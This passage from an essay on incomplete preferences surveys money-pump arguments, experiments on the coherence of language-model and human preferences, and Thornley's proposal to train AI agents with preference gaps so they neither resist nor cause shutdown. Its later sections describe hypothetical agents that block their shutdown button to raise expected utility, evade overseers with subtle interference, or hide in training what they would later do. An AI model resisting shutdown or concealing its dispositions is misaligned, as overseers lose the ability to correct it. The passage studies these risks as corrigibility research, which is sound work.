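Suppose the job-seeker prefers one gamble to another if it would pay her more as a clown and more as an accountant, however likely each job is. She then prefers an even chance of the two jobs at their usual pay to a gamble that pays $100 less in both but makes accountancy 90% likely. If she developed a strong preference for accountancy, she would choose the second gamble. By her present preferences that would be a mistake, so she has a reason to keep her preference gap.

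A committee like John and David has no such reason. If one member favours accountancy strongly enough, that member already wants the second gamble, so the committee doesn't prefer the first. So whether Williamson's argument succeeds seems to depend on how an agent ranks gambles whose outcomes lie on both sides of a gap. Thornley proposes agents that compare gambles roughly as the job-seeker does, following a condition he calls Timestep Dominance. He has also considered training agents to want to keep their current pattern of preferences, but says he wouldn't want to rely on that.

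### Strict preferences stay put

Thornley's main answer to the worry about trammelling is that trammelling can turn preference gaps into preferences but can't remove or reverse existing strict preferences. This is easy to check for agents that have transitive strict preferences and follow the Caprice rule. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y. The rule forbids X only if the agent has turned down some Z that it prefers to X. By transitivity, the agent also prefers Z to Y, so the rule forbids Y as well. The rule therefore never forbids X while allowing Y.

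He applies this to shutdown by arguing that resisting uses time, energy or computation that the agent could have used to do better at some length of trajectory. If the agent already strictly prefers not to resist for that reason, closing the gaps between lengths by trammelling won't make it start. An agent that leaves its shutdown button alone only because it has no preference either way lacks this protection.

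## Can an agent stay transitive while its preferences are incomplete?

Thornley's argument that trammelling does not change strict preferences and his proof that the Caprice rule is safe both assume that strict preferences are transitive. So the asymmetry thesis requires selection to make agents transitive without also making them complete. This could fail if preference gaps themselves make an agent intransitive once it has to choose between gambles, or if traders can only exploit intransitive preferences that are complete.

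### Two boxes and a coin

The philosopher Caspar Hare's puzzle, which appears in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* and *Hard Choices Made Harder*, involves a fair coin and two closed boxes. If the coin landed heads, box L contains a voucher for a skiing holiday and box R a voucher for a beach holiday. If it landed tails, the vouchers are swapped. Adding $20 to box L turns it into L+. The person choosing has a preference gap between the holidays that $20 is too little to close.

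| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| L | Skiing | Beach |
| L+ | Skiing and $20 | Beach and $20 |
| R | Beach | Skiing |

It seems that she should prefer L+ to R, because L+ is better than L, and L offers the same chances as R. But if the coin landed heads, L+ contains skiing and $20, R contains the beach, and she prefers neither. She also prefers neither if it landed tails. Since she doesn't prefer the contents of L+ in either case, it also seems that she needn't prefer L+.

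Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, calls the idea behind the second answer the Never Worse Principle: if one option never does worse than another, you shouldn't prefer the other. He argues that any plausible decision theory that allows incomplete preferences and obeys this principle violates transitivity.

The boxes alone don't quite show this. If the chooser were indifferent between L and R, transitivity would require her to prefer L+, which is L plus one dollar, to R. But the principle rules out that preference, so her lack of preference between L and R is a gap. Like the undecided job-seeker, she then has two gaps (between L and R, and between L+ and R) and one strict preference (for L+ over L), and her preferences are transitive.

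She can't escape so easily if there is a third prize that is plainly worse than both holidays, such as getting nothing. The example below adapts gambles from *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025). Each gamble depends on the same roll of a die.

| Gamble | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | Skiing and $40 | Beach and $20 | Nothing |
| X | Nothing | Beach and $20 | Skiing and $20 |
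| Y | Beach | Nothing | Skiing and $20 |
| Z | Beach | Skiing | Nothing |

W and X differ only in which numbers win the skiing holiday and in the extra $20 that W adds to it, so it is hard to see why anyone would not prefer W. For the same reason, she should prefer X to Y, because X adds $20 to the beach holiday, and Y to Z, because Y adds $20 to the skiing holiday. Transitivity then requires her to prefer W to Z. But Z never does worse than W, because she has a preference gap between their prizes on the first four numbers and both gambles give nothing on the last two. If she follows the Never Worse Principle, she has to give up either transitivity or one of the three easy comparisons. Francis and Gustafsson think that giving up comparisons like these would mean abandoning almost all reasoning about chances.

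### How much does this agent lose?

The four gambles contain an intransitive pattern simpler than a strict cycle, in which an agent prefers A to B and B to C but doesn't prefer A to C. W, Y and Z fit this pattern if she prefers W to Y, and W, X and Y fit it if she doesn't. The four gambles don't form a strict cycle, because she doesn't prefer Z to W. Suppose the agent has a gap between A and C, and a trader offers to swap its A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging $1 each time.

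If the agent flips a coin at the first offer and accepts, its strict preferences lead it through the other two swaps, and it ends up with A and $3 less. If it refuses, the trader leaves. Its average loss is therefore $1.50. In the earlier selection model, with one choice in a hundred exposing the flaw, its share falls from 50% to 1% in about 306 rounds, compared with 153 for the agent with a cycle and 1,840 for the coin-flipper in the souring tree.

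Doody argues that the money pump for transitivity is more serious than the one for completeness. The numbers support this for careless agents, but an agent that plans can avoid the loss from the transitivity pump too. If it follows the whole-plan version of the Caprice rule, it discards B because A is available, discards C because B is available, and keeps A. The simple version can still leave such an agent with C.

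A slightly stronger principle does produce a strict cycle. Suppose an agent prefers any gamble that does better in some states and worse in none, and ignores the states in which it has no preference. Francis and Gustafsson give an example like this one:

| Gamble | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Skiing and $20 | Beach | Skiing |
| Second | Skiing | Skiing and $20 | Beach |
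| Third | Beach | Skiing | Skiing and $20 |

The agent prefers the first gamble to the second because of the prizes they give on a roll of 1 or 2, the second to the third because of 3 or 4, and the third to the first because of 5 or 6. All three gambles offer the same prizes with the same chances, yet a trader can charge the agent for trading round the cycle. The preference gap between two holidays has led to intransitive preferences, the kind that selection should remove fastest. The agent can avoid the cycle by changing how it compares gambles, while keeping the gap between the holidays.

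### Judging gambles by their chances

Francis and Gustafsson recommend a rule called Stochastic Dominance. For each prize that either gamble could yield, the agent compares the two gambles' chances of yielding something at least as good. The agent prefers a gamble if its chance is never lower than the other's and is higher for at least one prize. Under this rule, the agent prefers L+ to R, and W to Z. Ralf Bader defended the same approach in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017).

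The drawback is that the chooser prefers L+ to R although she knows that, once she learns how the coin landed, she won't prefer what L+ contains to what R contains. Francis and Gustafsson reply that people can't always adopt now the attitude they expect to have later. Suppose one box contains a skiing voucher and $20 if the coin lands heads, but only the voucher if it lands tails, and another box does the reverse. The chooser knows that she will prefer one of these boxes after seeing the coin, but she should be indifferent between them now.

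They also argue that the reasons for choosing a gamble should come from the features of its prizes. In their example, a person can't rank a better-paid career as a lawyer against a more fulfilling one as a poet. If two gambles offer the same chance of each career, but one adds a dollar to both salaries, the gambles are equal in fulfilment and differ only in pay.

Selection gives a simpler reason to side with them. If a person flips a coin to choose between L+ and R, she gives up $10 on average. This is true whichever holiday selection favours, because both boxes have the same chance of each. Like the job-seeker who picks at random between clowning and the better accountancy offer, she loses out without anyone offering her a sequence of trades. This creates selection pressure towards Stochastic Dominance, but no pressure to close the preference gap between skiing and the beach.

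The job-seeker in the previous section already chooses this way. She prefers a gamble that would pay her more as a clown and more as an accountant, so she would take the version of L+ that offers those jobs. Her rule needs care when a gamble leaves out one of the jobs, however. Compare these three:

- an even chance of accountancy at $60,200 or clowning at $39,900
- accountancy at $60,100 for certain
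- an even chance of accountancy at $60,000 or clowning at $40,000

If she ignores clowning whenever one of the gambles rules it out, she prefers each gamble to the one below it but has no preference between the top and bottom gambles. She can stay transitive by refusing to rank a gamble that rules out a job against one that doesn't.

### Gambles whose prizes she wouldn't choose

In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) found a related conflict that involves independence instead of transitivity. A shopper wants more apples and more oranges, but has a preference gap between what he has and a trade that gains four of one fruit and loses two of the other. A lottery makes one of these two trades for him, each with a probability of one half. On average he gains an apple and an orange, so it seems he should prefer the lottery to what he has, even though he doesn't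 prefer either of its outcomes.

Under Lederman's Negative Dominance axiom, an agent may prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. He shows that this axiom conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options. He keeps the axiom, weakens independence, and proves that the resulting theory is consistent. The axiom allows a preference for L+ over R, since the chooser prefers skiing with $20 to skiing without it.

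Francis and Gustafsson reject the axiom. In their example, one job pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday, and the alternative is a gamble with even odds of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone could reasonably prefer the first job to the gamble without preferring it to either package.

Repeating the lotteries strengthens their case. If the shopper enters a hundred of Lederman's lotteries, he has a 99.9% chance of ending up with more apples and more oranges. If he has no preference about each lottery and flips a coin, he enters about fifty of them and forgoes about fifty of each fruit. Lederman's axiom would let him prefer the whole series if he judged it as one gamble, so he loses out only by judging the lotteries one at a time. An agent that weighs each lottery by its averages would enter them all, even without knowing that more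 were coming.

### Which pumps need completeness?

An agent can have preference gaps and stay transitive if it compares gambles sensibly. Whether losses would force it to be transitive is a separate question. *Money-Pump Arguments* lists the assumptions behind each money pump, and only some of the pumps require completeness.

| Requirement | Does the argument assume completeness? |
|---|---|
| No cycle of strict preferences | No |
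| No cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict one | No |
| Transitivity | Yes |
| Mixing two options with the same third option never reverses a preference | No |
| Mixing two options with the same third option always preserves a preference (independence) | Yes |
| Continuity | Yes |

The earlier example of an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C, shows why transitivity needs completeness. In the pump with the advance payment, an agent with a full cycle pays because it knows it would take C at the last offer. An agent with a gap may keep A at that offer. It can therefore refuse every trade and has no need to pay. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson argues that the money pump for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete.

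Gustafsson's book contains a longer pump, built for an agent that is indifferent between A and C. It also works on an agent with a gap between them if that agent follows his precaution principle. The trader offers A−, then B, then C+ (a slightly sweetened C), then C, and leaves as soon as the agent accepts. At the third offer, the agent would accept C+, because refusing might leave it with C and can't leave it with anything it prefers to C+. It would therefore take B at the second offer, since it prefers B to C+, and it pays at the first offer, since it prefers A− to B. But Gustafsson's pump for completeness already makes this kind of agent pay because of its gaps. An agent following the whole-plan Caprice rule refuses all four offers and keeps A.

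The same distinction applies to independence. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, but prefers a coin toss between Y and Z to one between X and Z. It holds the toss between Y and Z. The trader asks for $1 to go away, and says that otherwise he will offer X for Y if the coin lands on Y. The agent knows it would accept, which would in effect give it the toss it likes less, so it pays. If it instead had a preference gap between the two tosses, it could refuse to pay without going against any preference.

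Gustafsson has only what he calls almost a money-pump argument for continuity. Someone who would never risk sudden death for a second candy bar will pay a fixed fee to remove even the tiniest risk of death, so a trader can collect the fee in return for almost nothing. The argument doesn't work on an agent with a preference gap between the safe option and the risky ones.

### Is Suzumura consistency enough?

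Bradley argues that someone who accepts incomplete preferences should stop requiring full transitivity. If an agent ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, transitivity requires it to rank A at least as high as C, and it may have no good basis for doing so. He proposes Suzumura consistency instead, which forbids only cycles of weak preference that contain a strict one. This is the table's strongest condition on cycles that doesn't depend on completeness.

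His example is a teacher who knows each pupil's marks only as a range. She treats two pupils as level in a subject if their ranges overlap.

| Pupil | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

Ann is better than Bob at maths and level with him in English, so the teacher ranks her higher. The teacher ranks Bob and Carol the same, since each is better at one subject. Ann and Carol are level in both subjects, so the teacher leaves them unranked. Bradley thinks the teacher may infer that Ann is better than Carol but doesn't have to.

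If Carol's maths marks were one point higher, the teacher still wouldn't prefer either her or Bob. By the sweetening test, the teacher therefore has a gap between them rather than an indifference, so this doesn't violate transitivity. But her method does violate it with other marks. Suppose three pupils have 80–90, 70–79 and 60–69 in maths, and 50–60, 58–68 and 66–76 in English. The teacher prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, because the neighbouring English marks overlap. The first and third pupils' English marks don't overlap, so she has a gap between them, which Suzumura consistency allows.

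With a third subject, her method can break Bradley's condition as well.

| Pupil | Maths | English | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 80–90 | 65–85 | 60–70 |
| Eve | 60–70 | 80–90 | 65–85 |
| Fay | 65–85 | 60–70 | 80–90 |

Dan beats Eve at maths, Eve beats Fay at English and Fay beats Dan at history, and the marks overlap everywhere else. The teacher therefore ranks Dan above Eve, Eve above Fay and Fay above Dan, which is a strict cycle. Treating small differences as no difference is a natural way to end up with preference gaps, but it can also give an agent cycles.

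Bradley gives two further reasons for his condition. Preferences that satisfy it aren't vulnerable to money pumps, and an agent can always extend them to a complete and transitive ranking without reversing any strict preference. The first reason holds only for forcing money pumps. A careless agent with a gap between A and C still loses $1.50 to the trader who swaps its A for C, then C for B, then B for A.

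If selection acted only through money pumps, it would produce Suzumura consistency in agents that plan ahead and something closer to full transitivity in agents that don't. This is because the simple Caprice rule protects agents that don't plan ahead only if their strict preferences are transitive.

Payoff differences also favor closing the gap between A and C. Suppose selection has already shaped the agent's strict preferences, so that A pays more than B and B more than C. Then A pays more than C by the sum of the two differences. If the payoffs are $3, $2 and $1, an agent that flips a coin between A and C earns $1 less on average than one that picks A each time it faces that pair, and at the usual exposure its share falls to 1% in about 460 rounds. Closing this gap makes the agent transitive. The same argument doesn't apply to a gap between two options that aren't linked by a chain of strict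 preferences, though those options may still differ in payoff.

A chain of strict preferences can't cross the gaps that Thornley's shutdown proposal relies on, at least between whole trajectories. An agent that satisfies POST has strict preferences only between trajectories of the same length. If it prefers A to B and B to C, all three have the same length, whereas the gaps the proposal relies on are between trajectories of different lengths.

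## What do experiments on people, animals and AI models show?

Most recent experiments on AI preferences use large language models, programs that generate text and can say what they would choose. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed pairs of these to 23 models and told them to answer only "A" or "B". For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options.

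Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by a model's average confidence, meaning how consistently it picked the same outcome when the question was repeated or the options were reordered. Larger models were more confident and less cyclic. Among the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. The researchers concluded that preferences become more complete and more transitive as models grow, and that a single utility function predicts the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

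### Two measures that move together

The measures of incompleteness and cycles are mathematically linked, so their declining together may count less against the asymmetry thesis than it first appears to. If a model has a complete and transitive ranking, and each of its answers independently fits that ranking with probability q, then its answers about three outcomes form a cycle with probability q(1 − q).

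| Answers that fit the ranking | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 21% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

A model would therefore show both trends if its ranking stayed the same and its answers merely became more consistent.

Preference gaps can also look like cycles. If an experimenter makes the undecided job-seeker choose, she might flip a coin between clowning and either accountancy job, but always take the better-paid accountancy job over the worse-paid one. A quarter of the time, she will then pick clowning over the better-paid job and the worse-paid job over clowning. Those choices form a cycle with her preference for more pay. Her preferences are transitive, but she produces cycles as often as someone who answers every question at random.

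In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they picked, so that their choices had consequences. In one experiment, each model was given 900 pairs of questions, mostly from the website Quora, and answered the one it chose from each pair. More capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67 with a general capability index) and stronger preferences (0.51).

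In another experiment, the models chose between work assignments from 44 occupations. More capable models again had stronger preferences. The evidence that they had fewer cycles was weaker, because some models tended to pick whichever option was in a particular position. When Wang and colleagues excluded the models with the strongest position bias, the correlation between cycles and capability was only −0.25 for the work assignments, which could easily be chance, but it was still −0.60 for the Quora questions.

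Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all the models, since a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable if the concern is exploitation, because a trader who controls the order of the options could get a model that always picks the first one to accept any swap. But we can't infer from this habit which option the model prefers, so losing the habit isn't evidence that its preferences became transitive.

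### Several rankings in one model

Random error around a single ranking can't explain all the cycles. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models. The models compared cities by population, isotopes by half-life and jokes by funniness, and chose which people a runaway car should hit. Each task had 50 items, and each model saw every pair in both orders and under four wordings.

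Suppose a model picks A over B in 80% of trials and B over C in 70%. If its answers came from one ranking with the same kind of noise on every item, it would pick A over C in at least 80%. In nearly every combination of model and task, Chawla and colleagues found larger violations of this condition than such noise would produce, and the violations remained when they held the wording and order fixed. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b would rather sacrifice a male athlete than a male executive, and a male executive than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

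This condition also fails when there are preference gaps but no cycles. The job-seeker always takes the better accountancy offer over the worse one, and takes the worse one over clowning half the time. The condition then requires her to take the better offer over clowning every time, but she does so only half the time. So not every violation has to be a cycle. The athlete example looks like a real cycle, though, because a gap would not produce a strong preference for the old woman's sacrifice over the athlete's.

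Chawla and colleagues explain the violations by supposing that a model contains several consistent rankings and uses one of them for each answer. This often predicted the models' answers better than a single ranking did. The effective number of rankings ranged from 1 to almost 5. A single ranking was enough for Google's Gemma 4 31B on three of the tasks, but the jokes required about three. The highest estimates are less certain, because the method reliably recovered up to four rankings from artificial data but did worse with five.

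A mixture like this can behave just like an agent with a preference gap. Suppose a model switches at random between the rankings of the two committee members described earlier, one of whom favours clowning and the other accountancy. It will choose clowning over either accountancy offer half the time, and will always choose the better offer over the worse one. If it draws a new ranking at every step of the souring tree, it will lose as often as the coin-flipper.

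The results on factual tasks are a reason for some caution about calling these rankings preferences. It took nearly five rankings to account for the answers that the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 7B gave about city populations, and these rankings are more likely to be competing guesses than different sets of values.

### What a forced choice hides

All three studies made the models choose, so a model that would rather decline or had no preference still had to name an option. This can greatly affect the results. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives differently depending on nationality. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared the same 11 countries using two scales. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but picked "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

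Other models also often give neutral answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models what they preferred and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Depending on the model, between 48% and 100% of responses were neutral. The study excluded these responses because they would have created too many ties for the rankings it needed, but a study of incompleteness would have to keep them.

However, a neutral answer doesn't show whether the model is indifferent or has a gap. "Depends" might also mean that the question left out something the model needs to know. Models can also fail to recognise incomparability. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a list of somebody's preferences and asked them to compare bundles that the list left unranked. In one set of tests, two models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they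 got every comparison right when the list did settle it. These models were reasoning about someone else's preferences, but the result is a reason not to rely on them to report their own gaps.

Whether forced choice is a problem also depends on the definition of preference. Under Thornley's behavioural definition, a model that reliably picks the same option prefers it, so high confidence is evidence against a gap between those two options. But if having a gap means that the agent would keep what it has when it could, a forced choice can't reveal the gap, because it doesn't let the agent keep what it has. Under either definition, when the model is not confident, its confidence alone can't tell us whether there is a gap.

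The mathematics used to analyse the answers doesn't help distinguish a preference gap from indifference. Buchanan and Foster (2026) explain in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that when a model must answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), it turns its internal scores into an answer by the same rule as a standard economic model of choice. Economists can therefore read the scores as utilities. But a model with a gap would still have a score for each answer, and two nearly equal scores would look like indifference. Buchanan and Foster found that models made coherent choices about economic matters but were sensitive to irrelevant details such as the position of an option.

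Forced choice may also affect what models learn, because developers often train language models on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that this procedure generally makes people state a preference even when they find the responses incomparable. Training on such data could push models towards completeness even if nobody exploits their preference gaps.

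### How to test for a gap

Mazeika and colleagues came close to a sweetening test when they investigated models that always answer "A". GPT-4o answered "A" whether $3,000 or a car was listed first. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car in both when they lowered it to $1,000. They concluded that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Averaging the two orders, which turns such answers into an even split, also made utility functions fit the models' choices better.

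But the steps were too large to rule out a gap. If GPT-4o was indifferent at $3,000, it should have taken the money in both orders at $3,100. If it still answered "A" both times but reliably preferred $3,100 to $3,000, that would be evidence of a gap. Indifference would also require $3,000 to be almost exactly the car's value to the model, which would be a coincidence unless the experimenters had searched for that amount.

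Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used finer steps. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome, from least to most desirable. They had the model choose between every version and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair, and counted how often it chose the version. A model passed for a given ladder and statement if this rate never fell as the outcome improved.

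Without step-by-step reasoning, the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 25%, 54% and 41% of the time, from smallest to largest. With reasoning, they passed 58%, 74% and 59% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues concluded that even the most capable models are often incoherent and that coherence doesn't simply increase with capability. This disagrees with the trend Mazeika and colleagues found, though Ajayi and colleagues covered fewer kinds of model and used a stricter test.

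The test doesn't identify gaps, because an agent with a gap can pass or fail depending on how it chooses. An agent whose gap covered the whole ladder would pass only about one time in 550 if it flipped a coin in every trial, since its seven rates would rise and fall by chance. If it always took the first option, its rate would be exactly 50% on every rung and it would always pass. The behaviour that Ajayi and colleagues count as incoherence might therefore be cycles, noise or gaps.

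A proper sweetening test needs at least the three comparisons used earlier for the two careers. Let X and Y be the two options, and let Y+ be a slightly improved version of Y.

| Comparison | Indifferent between X and Y | Gap between X and Y | Strict cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y+ or Y | Y+ | Y+ | Y+ |
| Y or X | Either | Either | Y |
| Y+ or X | Y+ | Either | X |

Comparing Y+ with Y checks that the agent notices and wants the improvement. Testing a soured option provides a further check. The experimenter should vary the order and wording so that a habit of picking the first option isn't mistaken for a preference.

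Twenty trials would usually be enough to distinguish indifference from a preference gap if an indifferent agent picked Y+ over X 95% of the time and an agent with a gap did so 50% of the time. The agent with a gap would pick Y+ at least 15 times in only about one experiment in 50, and the indifferent agent would almost never pick it fewer than 15 times. But the trials have to be independent. Ajayi and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero, so asking the same question ten times would mostly give the same answer.

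Noise is a harder problem, because an agent with a complete ranking may compare similar jobs accurately but make many mistakes when jobs differ in several ways. It would then always choose Y+ over Y and still seem undecided between Y+ and X. One remedy is to increase the improvement in small steps. A noisy agent should choose the improved job a little more often at each step, while an agent with a gap should not change its choices until the improvement is large enough. This difference could be hard to see in practice, since the edges of a gap may also be blurred.

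None of these language model studies distinguishes a preference gap from both indifference and noise. Chawla and colleagues rule out one kind of noise, but only by comparing a single ranking with several complete ones.

### Pumping money out of people

Economists have studied human inconsistencies partly through preference reversals, in which someone typically chooses a safer bet over a riskier one but puts a higher price on the riskier one. *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* notes that the opposite reversal is much rarer, so if noise is the cause, it would have to favour one direction.

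Suppose she values the risky bet at $5.50 and the safe one at $3.50. An experimenter can swap her risky bet for the safe one, buy the safe one from her for $3.50, and sell her the risky one for $5.50. She then has the risky bet again and $2 less. Her preferences form a cycle because she prefers the risky bet to $4.50, $4.50 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the risky one.

In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) found that such reversals became less common when they exploited them. Auctions can also reduce reversals. In one set of experiments, people showed reversals in the first round, but after five rounds with immediate feedback their bids generally agreed with their choices.

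These come closest to direct evidence that losses remove cycles. But people also stopped making reversals, without being money-pumped, in an experiment that let them watch the lotteries played before they chose. Some of the improvement may therefore come from understanding the bets better.

A reversal could also come from a preference gap. If a person has no preference between the risky bet and any amount from $3 to $6, she has no single price for it and has to pick a number when the experimenter asks for one. She may say $5.50 as a seller and still be willing to exchange the bet for another bet she values at $3.50. If she learns to name prices that fit her choices, she may have adopted a habit that hides the gap.

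### How much could shoppers lose?

In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) used records of food spending in the American Midwest between 1991 and 1993 to calculate how much money a trader could extract from shoppers.

Suppose, to illustrate the measure, that bread costs $2 and cheese costs $1 in the first week, and a shopper buys six loaves and two cheeses for $14. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and she buys two loaves and six cheeses, again for $14. Each week she could have bought the other week's basket for $10, so her choices suggest that she prefers each basket to the other, even when it costs $4 more. A trader who bought each basket in the week it cost $10 and sold it to her for $14 in the other week could make $8 out of the $28 she spent.

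Echenique and colleagues found many violations, but the trader would have gained little from most of them. Once they allowed for measurement error, they could not reject the hypothesis that the shoppers were rational. An earlier version, *Revealed Preference Tests using Supermarket Data* (2010), reports that most households departed only slightly from rationality.

Losses this small would make selection slow. The measured loss is also only what a trader could take in principle, since no one was trading with these households this way.

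The shoppers' violations might come from preference gaps. If the shopper in the example has a gap between the two baskets that $4 doesn't close, she can buy either one in either week without going against a preference. The method treats each purchase as a preference for what she bought, so it records a contradiction. Her needs could also have changed between the two weeks, for example if she ran out of cheese.

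Laboratory subjects make similar mistakes. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who repeatedly divided a budget among three assets. Only 20 people's choices fit some utility function perfectly, but at least 68% of people wasted less than a tenth of their budget through inconsistency. We can't tell from this measure of waste whether a person violated completeness or transitivity.

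*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) reviews cases in which people's preferences depend on how the experimenter asks about them. In one case, 48% of 104 people selected an option when they had to choose between two, but only 12% of 170 people favoured it in a matching procedure, where people adjust one option until it is as good as the other. This suggests that many people had no settled ranking, although the two procedures may instead have led them to consider different features of the options.

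*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) examines how to tell indifference from incompleteness in people. One way is to let people pay a few cents to postpone a decision. An indifferent person has nothing to gain by waiting, but someone with a preference gap may hope to resolve it with more thought. Paying to wait doesn't prove that there is a gap, though, because someone who has a preference but isn't sure what it is might also pay.

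### Jays and raisins

Animals can't report a preference gap, but they can choose intransitively. The biologist Thomas Waite offered gray jays raisins in tubes, with larger rewards placed deeper. The birds favoured one raisin over two deeper ones, and two over three that were deeper still, but they didn't favour one raisin over three.

The jays' choices show that a natural forager can violate transitivity, but not that the jays got less food as a result, since intransitive choice can be beneficial, as in the foraging models discussed earlier. The experiment also tested only one improvement at a time against the difficulty of reaching it. To look for a preference gap, an experimenter would have to add a little food to one of the extreme options and see whether the birds' choices changed.

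### Do the two properties change at different speeds?

None of these studies compares how quickly cycles and gaps disappear under the same pressure. Mazeika et al. and Wang et al. compare different models, which also differ in size, data and training. Wang et al. had no access to versions of the models from before the later stages of training, so they could not tell which stage produced a preference. A trend across increasingly capable models could come from selection against losses, better understanding of the questions, or training on forced choices.

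The experiments on reversals follow the same people under pressure, but they track no other inconsistency. *GARP for Kids*, which studies how violations of transitivity change with age, is closer to the comparisons between models. It also looks at mathematical ability, which raises the same question of whether people's preferences become more consistent or people just get better at the task.

To compare how fast selection removes cycles and gaps, an experimenter would have to follow one agent through training that penalised the losses from both, and use sweetening tests along the way to count the gaps separately.

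## How do shutdown proposals use preference gaps, and can gaps be trained?

Thornley proposes that developers train agents to have preference gaps by rewarding them for it, rather than wait to see whether selection spares the gaps. He hopes this will solve what he calls the shutdown problem, which is to build an agent that shuts down when somebody presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

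### Why complete preferences are a problem

The simple theorem in *The shutdown problem* is the argument given earlier about a money-making agent. Without preference gaps, the agent can lack a preference between a short trajectory and at most one of the long ones, because any change in earnings breaks indifference. It ranks long trajectories that earn more above the short one and those that earn less below it. It therefore has some reason to stop people from pressing the button when it prefers the long trajectory, and some reason to get the button pressed when it prefers the short one.

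Whether the agent acts on these reasons depends on further assumptions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* lists the assumptions of a fuller theorem, including that the agent reasons backwards from its later choices and doesn't mind interfering with the button as such. Thornley thinks training the agent to mind is worth trying but wouldn't rely on it. Overseers may miss subtle interference and so fail to penalise it. The agent may learn to avoid only the methods that training punished, or it may realise that it is in training and hide what it would do later.

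### POST and Timestep Dominance

Thornley gives up completeness instead. An agent that satisfies POST prefers a long trajectory that earns $2 to an equally long one that earns $1, but it has no preference between either of these and a short one, and would still have none if the $2 became $2 million.

Thornley argues that a competent agent never has to choose between allowing and resisting shutdown when the two lead to trajectories of different lengths, because whatever it does, it gives every possible shutdown time some probability. If it did face that choice, it would sometimes resist, since by Thornley's definition an agent without a preference chooses at random. An agent that gave some shutdown time zero probability could never raise that probability by updating on evidence, and it would be betting everything it had against shutdown at that time for no gain. A competent agent's options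 are therefore lotteries that allow all the same lengths and differ in how likely each length is.

Thornley proposes Timestep Dominance for these choices. The agent prefers one lottery to another if it does at least as well conditional on shutdown at each time, and better conditional on shutdown at some time. In his example, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone or give up one unit of utility to block it.

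| Action | Total utility if shutdown comes early | Total utility if shutdown comes late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Block | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its expected total will block the button, but one that follows Timestep Dominance will leave it alone, because Leave gives one unit more no matter when shutdown comes. Block has the higher average only because it makes the late column more likely, and the second agent has no preference between the columns.

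Comparing options column by column can be a mistake. Thornley discusses James Joyce's example of a shady character who wants $10 to protect your car. Whether or not your windshield ends up smashed, you would rather not have paid, yet you should pay, because paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely. The column-by-column comparison fails in this case because you prefer paying and keeping your windshield intact to saving the $10 and ending up with a smashed one. An agent that satisfies POST has no corresponding preference for a late shutdown over an early one.

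The proposal depends on Thornley's claim, mentioned earlier, that resisting shutdown almost always uses up something. If blocking used up nothing, the two actions would be equally good in each column, and the agent might block at random.

### From gaps to a refusal to pay

A gap between trajectories doesn't by itself determine how an agent ranks lotteries, so Thornley derives Timestep Dominance (renamed Neutrality in the 2025 paper). He first argues that the agent will have preferences only between lotteries with the same set of possible lengths. When two lotteries have no length in common, this follows from Lederman's Negative Dominance axiom. The argument is harder when they share some but not all lengths. Suppose each gamble below depends on the same roll of a die.

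| Gamble | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

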